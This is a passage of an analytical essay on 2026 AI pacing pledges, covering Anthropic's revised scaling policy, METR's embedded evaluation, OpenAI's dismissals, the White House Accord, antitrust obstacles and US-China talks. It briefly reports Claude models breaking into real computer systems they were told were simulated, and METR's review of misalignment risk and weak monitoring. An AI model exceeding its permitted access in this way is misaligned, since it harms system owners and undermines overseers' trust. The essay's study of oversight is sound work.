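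MIRI replies that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so it could be monitored without monitoring everyone. Governments already restrict some research on nuclear and chemical weapons. Without limits on research, MIRI argues, the compute threshold would keep falling until inspectors had to worry about consumer computers, which would require surveillance of far more people.

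The last point is the most persuasive. A government that wants a compute limit to last for decades can't ignore research, and the table of shrinking clusters shows why even five years might be difficult. But the weapons precedents are weaker than they look, because nuclear weapons work needs rare materials and large facilities, while AI researchers publish openly and can test many ideas on rented chips. The estimate of how many people could contribute also depends on the skill staying scarce. If a widely available model can do competent AI research, anyone with enough access to it could contribute, and governments would have to monitor how people use the model. They could monitor only customers who run thousands of agents at once, which would spare most users but miss small projects.

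## What companies and governments have done since the pledges

Companies can slow their own work without verification, and governments can start talks before inspectors exist, so their actions since June 2026 are evidence of how seriously they take the pledges. Their earlier actions are also relevant. By June, AI developers had already ignored one request to pause, and Anthropic had written and then replaced its own pause commitment.

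### The commitment Anthropic changed

The open letter of 2023 drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Felstead thinks this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow.

That September Anthropic adopted voluntary rules that required it to protect a model better if the model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon. In the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the stronger protections, called ASL-3, included enough security to keep most attackers from stealing the model. Anthropic promised that if a model in training turned out to be as capable as one that needed this security, "we will pause training until we have implemented" the security. If temporary measures failed, the company would withdraw the model from customers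 or delete its weights.

Anthropic's promise did not depend on what its rivals did, with one exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that its models would then add little to the total risk. It would publicly acknowledge lowering them and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from February 24, made that footnote's reasoning central. The company now lists what it will do regardless of others separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In an appendix, Anthropic names two situations in which it would still delay development. In the first, it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a "highly capable"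 model, defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

That leaves out situations where a close rival is careless, or where nobody can tell whether it is. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. So more than three months before the June essay, the company's policy had already become a conditional pledge, and it too lacked a way to find out what rivals are doing.

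Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change at the time. First, tests of dangerous capabilities had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results didn't show that they were dangerous. Stronger models were available by the time laboratory trials finished. Second, federal policy had shifted toward competitiveness and away from regulation. Third, the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve alone; a RAND report calls the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider relayed by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition".

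Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this the most significant update the policy has had. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company is basically giving up on hard commitments and will instead rely on arguments that seem reasonable to itself. Anthropic's central argument is sound but limited. A lone pause could let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, but the company acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It dropped the promise because it expected keeping it to become burdensome, which is when a promise to pause would have started to matter. Dropping it required the approval of the company's own board and a notice on its website. By July 8 the company had revised the policy four more times, but the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has the appendix on competitors.

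### Nine hours in September

In June, the day before Anthropic's essay appeared, OpenAI published a report arguing that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The staff letter followed on July 28, and 1,134 people signed it on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the idea of racing at all costs "absurd", as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity.

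On Saturday, September 12, the heads of four rival labs endorsed slowing down, all within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern. About an hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed at 7 p.m., adding that the details needed working through. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

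Late that night David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without a law requiring it. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season ploy. Sacks thinks product liability should discipline AI companies and opposes having officials approve models, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). He called the public mood "a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

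The challenge to slow down alone was a fair one, since a company can do so without a treaty, inspector or act of Congress. Amodei had already argued in his essay that the American lead over China limits how far anyone can slow. That is a reason not to slow by two years, but it doesn't explain why a company couldn't slow by a month. The commercial reasons are stronger. According to Axios, roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to expectations of AI growth, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had been preparing very large share offerings. Altman accepted that a company could act alone. He said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety, and that it would follow Anthropic in admitting evaluators, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

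### Whether anyone slowed down

These are the main steps that companies had taken or promised by early December.

| Step | Who | Date | Direct delay to development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting off a stock market listing | OpenAI | September 2026 | None |
| Admitting embedded evaluators | Anthropic | October 2026 | None |
| Waiting before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | Anthropic | November 2026 | Up to 14 days per model |
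| Starting the next pretraining run late | Anthropic | November 2026 to January 2027 | At least six weeks, once |
| Forming safety teams and hiring outside auditors | Six companies | Due December 31, 2026 | None |

Only two of these steps would slow anything, and both come from the company that proposed pacing. They are also recent and small compared with the pace of the work. METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, concluded that the company was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a standard capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. With other developers' models included, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed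 that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speedup.

Only one stage of training at Anthropic is starting late. Even if all work there had stopped for six weeks, a year at double speed would still bring 1.77 years of progress at the old pace.

METR's visit ended on October 29, so its findings don't cover the November steps. A company may also be speeding up, but less than it otherwise would have. Still, the public evidence doesn't show that any frontier company has measurably slowed. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Frequent releases don't prove fast research, but they would be surprising from a company that had decided to pace itself.

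METR's uncertainty is a problem for any future pacing agreement. Its staff had internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI, and about fifteen interviews, but still said they wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. If Anthropic had cut its pace by a third, from 2 to 1.33, it would still have been within that range. So even the best-placed outsiders in the industry could not have confirmed that a company had kept a promise as large as slowing down by a third.

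### What evaluators inside a company can find out

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. SecureBio and Accenture are also working as evaluators. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

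METR's reviews that autumn were a small trial of verification, because the reviewers had different degrees of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the first to appear, was published on October 20 and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The reviewers' best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples found only in the private version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than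 the public evidence suggested.

Outsiders who read the private report could therefore correct the public account, but they couldn't check the private report itself because they had no logs to compare it with. Anthropic could have vetoed this review under terms that predate the October arrangement, but it didn't request any redactions.

In the second, deeper trial, METR kept the equivalent of two or three full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 and took no payment beyond free use of the company's models. METR found a gap between the company's public and internal accounts. In August Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor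 of 1.97 from one of the company's own leading indicators.

The difference between "less than two" and "about two" matters because the February policy defines a highly capable model by a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and reaching that level brings duties such as outside review of a heavily redacted report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The February policy uses 2018–2024 as its baseline and METR uses 2024–25, so nobody can say for certain. Anthropic itself judges whether it has reached the level at which its promises take effect, and the same data can honestly be read either way.

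Anthropic's redactions prevent the public from settling the matter. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, so its role is much like that of the neutral inspector Coe and Vaynman suggest. This arrangement protects Anthropic's methods, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would have to trust METR.

Outside access had one clear success, almost by accident, when having to give records to METR led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, during security tests run by an outside partner, had broken into real computer systems that they had been told were simulated. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how, in August, staff assembling material for METR came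 across transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few people, and that its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic permits. The point about authority is the hardest to answer, but the concern about independence is weaker than it was in September, since METR has now published conclusions that Anthropic must have found unwelcome. METR's access also extends beyond Anthropic, since Google, Meta and OpenAI took part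 in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) as well and let it use their most capable internal models.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

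The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the firings had made remaining staff less willing to disagree openly about safety.

Outsiders haven't seen the messages and can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company may have legitimate rules about what information can leave the company, and a researcher may reasonably think those rules hinder evaluators. The dispute affects verification because interviews and whistleblower programs depend on employees knowing what they are allowed to say. Employees at frontier companies now have a reason to consult a lawyer before telling an evaluator something awkward. An agreement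 that relied on information from staff would need to give them a written right to speak to inspectors, and give inspectors a way to reach them without going through management.

### The White House Accord

The US government's main step has been the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On December 3 the White House gave deadlines for this, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

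Under the Accord, six companies are expected to accept outside checks, including some that had never promised to. This still falls well short of Amodei's model, in which supervisors work inside banks and the law guarantees their access. The companies choose and pay the auditors, who will be in place a month before the standards are. The deadlines apply to how companies control their risks and don't limit how fast they work. If the audits go well, some people will become familiar with each company's records, and any later pacing agreement would need people with that knowledge.

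### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. A few kinds are so reliably harmful that courts condemn them without hearing any justification, and agreements to limit output are among them. Companies that jointly stop developing and releasing products are, at least in form, limiting output.

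Safety may not be a defense to an antitrust claim. In the 1970s an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, whom a federal promise of leniency would not bind.

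A company's legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer and other developers of similar models pause, then resume work once the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and calls the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact, but one company's failed test can still stop another's work. A formal pact carries the most legal risk. Commitments, notice to rivals, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause hold, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement exists.

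On September 18, six days after the chief executives' endorsements and before any formal pact existed, chatbot subscribers filed the first lawsuit, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The case looks weak on the public evidence. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* in 2007, plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar behavior by rivals is not enough. Beyond their written endorsements, these companies haven't obviously behaved alike. Still, conditional pledges work by letting each company know that the others are willing, and a lawyer trying to prove an agreement would look for evidence like four endorsements in nine hours.

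Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety. Most lawyers who have addressed the question would not go that far. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts in November, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Felstead also opposes a general dispensation, because the industry is already concentrated and companies could use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and he would like them to explain when a pausing arrangement would get a full hearing.

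His cleanest solution is a law, because companies that stop when a statute orders them to aren't conspiring. Encouragement from the White House isn't a substitute, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known of it and tacitly approved. The Accord probably doesn't raise this antitrust problem, since hiring an auditor doesn't restrict anyone's output, but an informal understanding about the speed of AI development might.

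The law explains some of what companies have done. Anthropic's 14-day wait and its late training run are legally safe because they are unilateral. Similar steps by other companies would be just as safe, so the law doesn't explain why nobody else has taken them.

### Washington and Beijing

Every version of the pledge depends on China, and the US and Chinese governments have so far agreed on very little. Officials held one formal meeting about AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, around the time of a Chinese state visit to Washington, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded these steps in a footnote to his November essay.

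Amodei has ranked the agreements he thinks the two sides might reach. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as helping people make biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and limiting the speed of self-improvement would be harder still. The hotline is more modest than any of these because it doesn't restrict anything. It lets a government explain an accident before the other side mistakes it for an attack, provided the government knows about the accident and wants to report it. That may help a good deal in a crisis, but it provides no information about what either country is training.

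Meanwhile, the United States has kept tightening its controls on technology. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale by training on the models' answers. In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended the practice as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The rule that restricts Chinese companies' use of rented chips took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Amodei's third step combines talks with China and "holding the line on export controls".

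To the Chinese government, that combination probably looks like an offer to freeze the AI race while its rival is ahead. Its 2023 *Global AI Governance Initiative* called for keeping AI under human control, and also opposed forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' development and using technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. On this view, restraint is acceptable only if it applies to everyone and isn't a pretext for denying China chips.

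Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai read Anthropic's June proposal in that spirit, though their analysis uses measured language. They infer from the proposal's conditions that the arrangement can't survive unless both the United States and China take part. They also see the proposal as part of a longer strategy in which Anthropic has combined defense work, a reputation for cybersecurity and policy advocacy. They doubt that Anthropic is a neutral party, though they don't object to the proposal's stated logic.

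Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar "we'd-better-stop moment". That may be true of its AI companies, but some of its leading scientists have supported limits on AI. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, joined Western researchers including Yoshua Bengio in proposing red lines, one of which was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This is narrower than a pause, and scientists don't speak for the Communist Party, but it suggests that a limit on self-improvement, which Amodei thinks would be among the hardest things to agree on, might be easier to discuss in China than a halt proposed by an American company.

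### The charge of self-interest

People who distrust the pledges have two main explanations for them. One is regulatory capture, since a large company can afford evaluators, lawyers and waiting periods that a small rival can't. The other is that warnings about dangerous products advertise how powerful the products are, which is useful before selling shares. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) anticipated both accusations in June. Critics of the staff letter added a third, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) said all of this criticism had merit, and Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

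The accusation that the warnings were meant to help sell shares fits the dates for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. Anthropic filed for its listing just before the June essay and completed it on November 19, in the largest initial public offering on record. OpenAI postponed its listing and gave safety as the reason. But Amodei published his toughest proposals, along with the 14-day wait, after Anthropic had raised its money, which suggests that his warnings were not only a sales pitch.

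On regulatory capture, Anthropic can point to its own policy, under which it asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Amodei argues more broadly that a leading company can pull others toward better practices because they compete for the same recruits and customers. He also says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. He admits that staying in front also speeds up the whole field. This admission is awkward because his theory and plain commercial ambition would both lead a company to build the best model as fast as is prudent.

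Most of what the companies have done since June fits either explanation. Evaluators, auditors and endorsements require little sacrifice from them. Restraint that a rival could exploit would be better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's six-week delay of its next training run is the only example so far that comes close, and no competitor has said that it will do the same.
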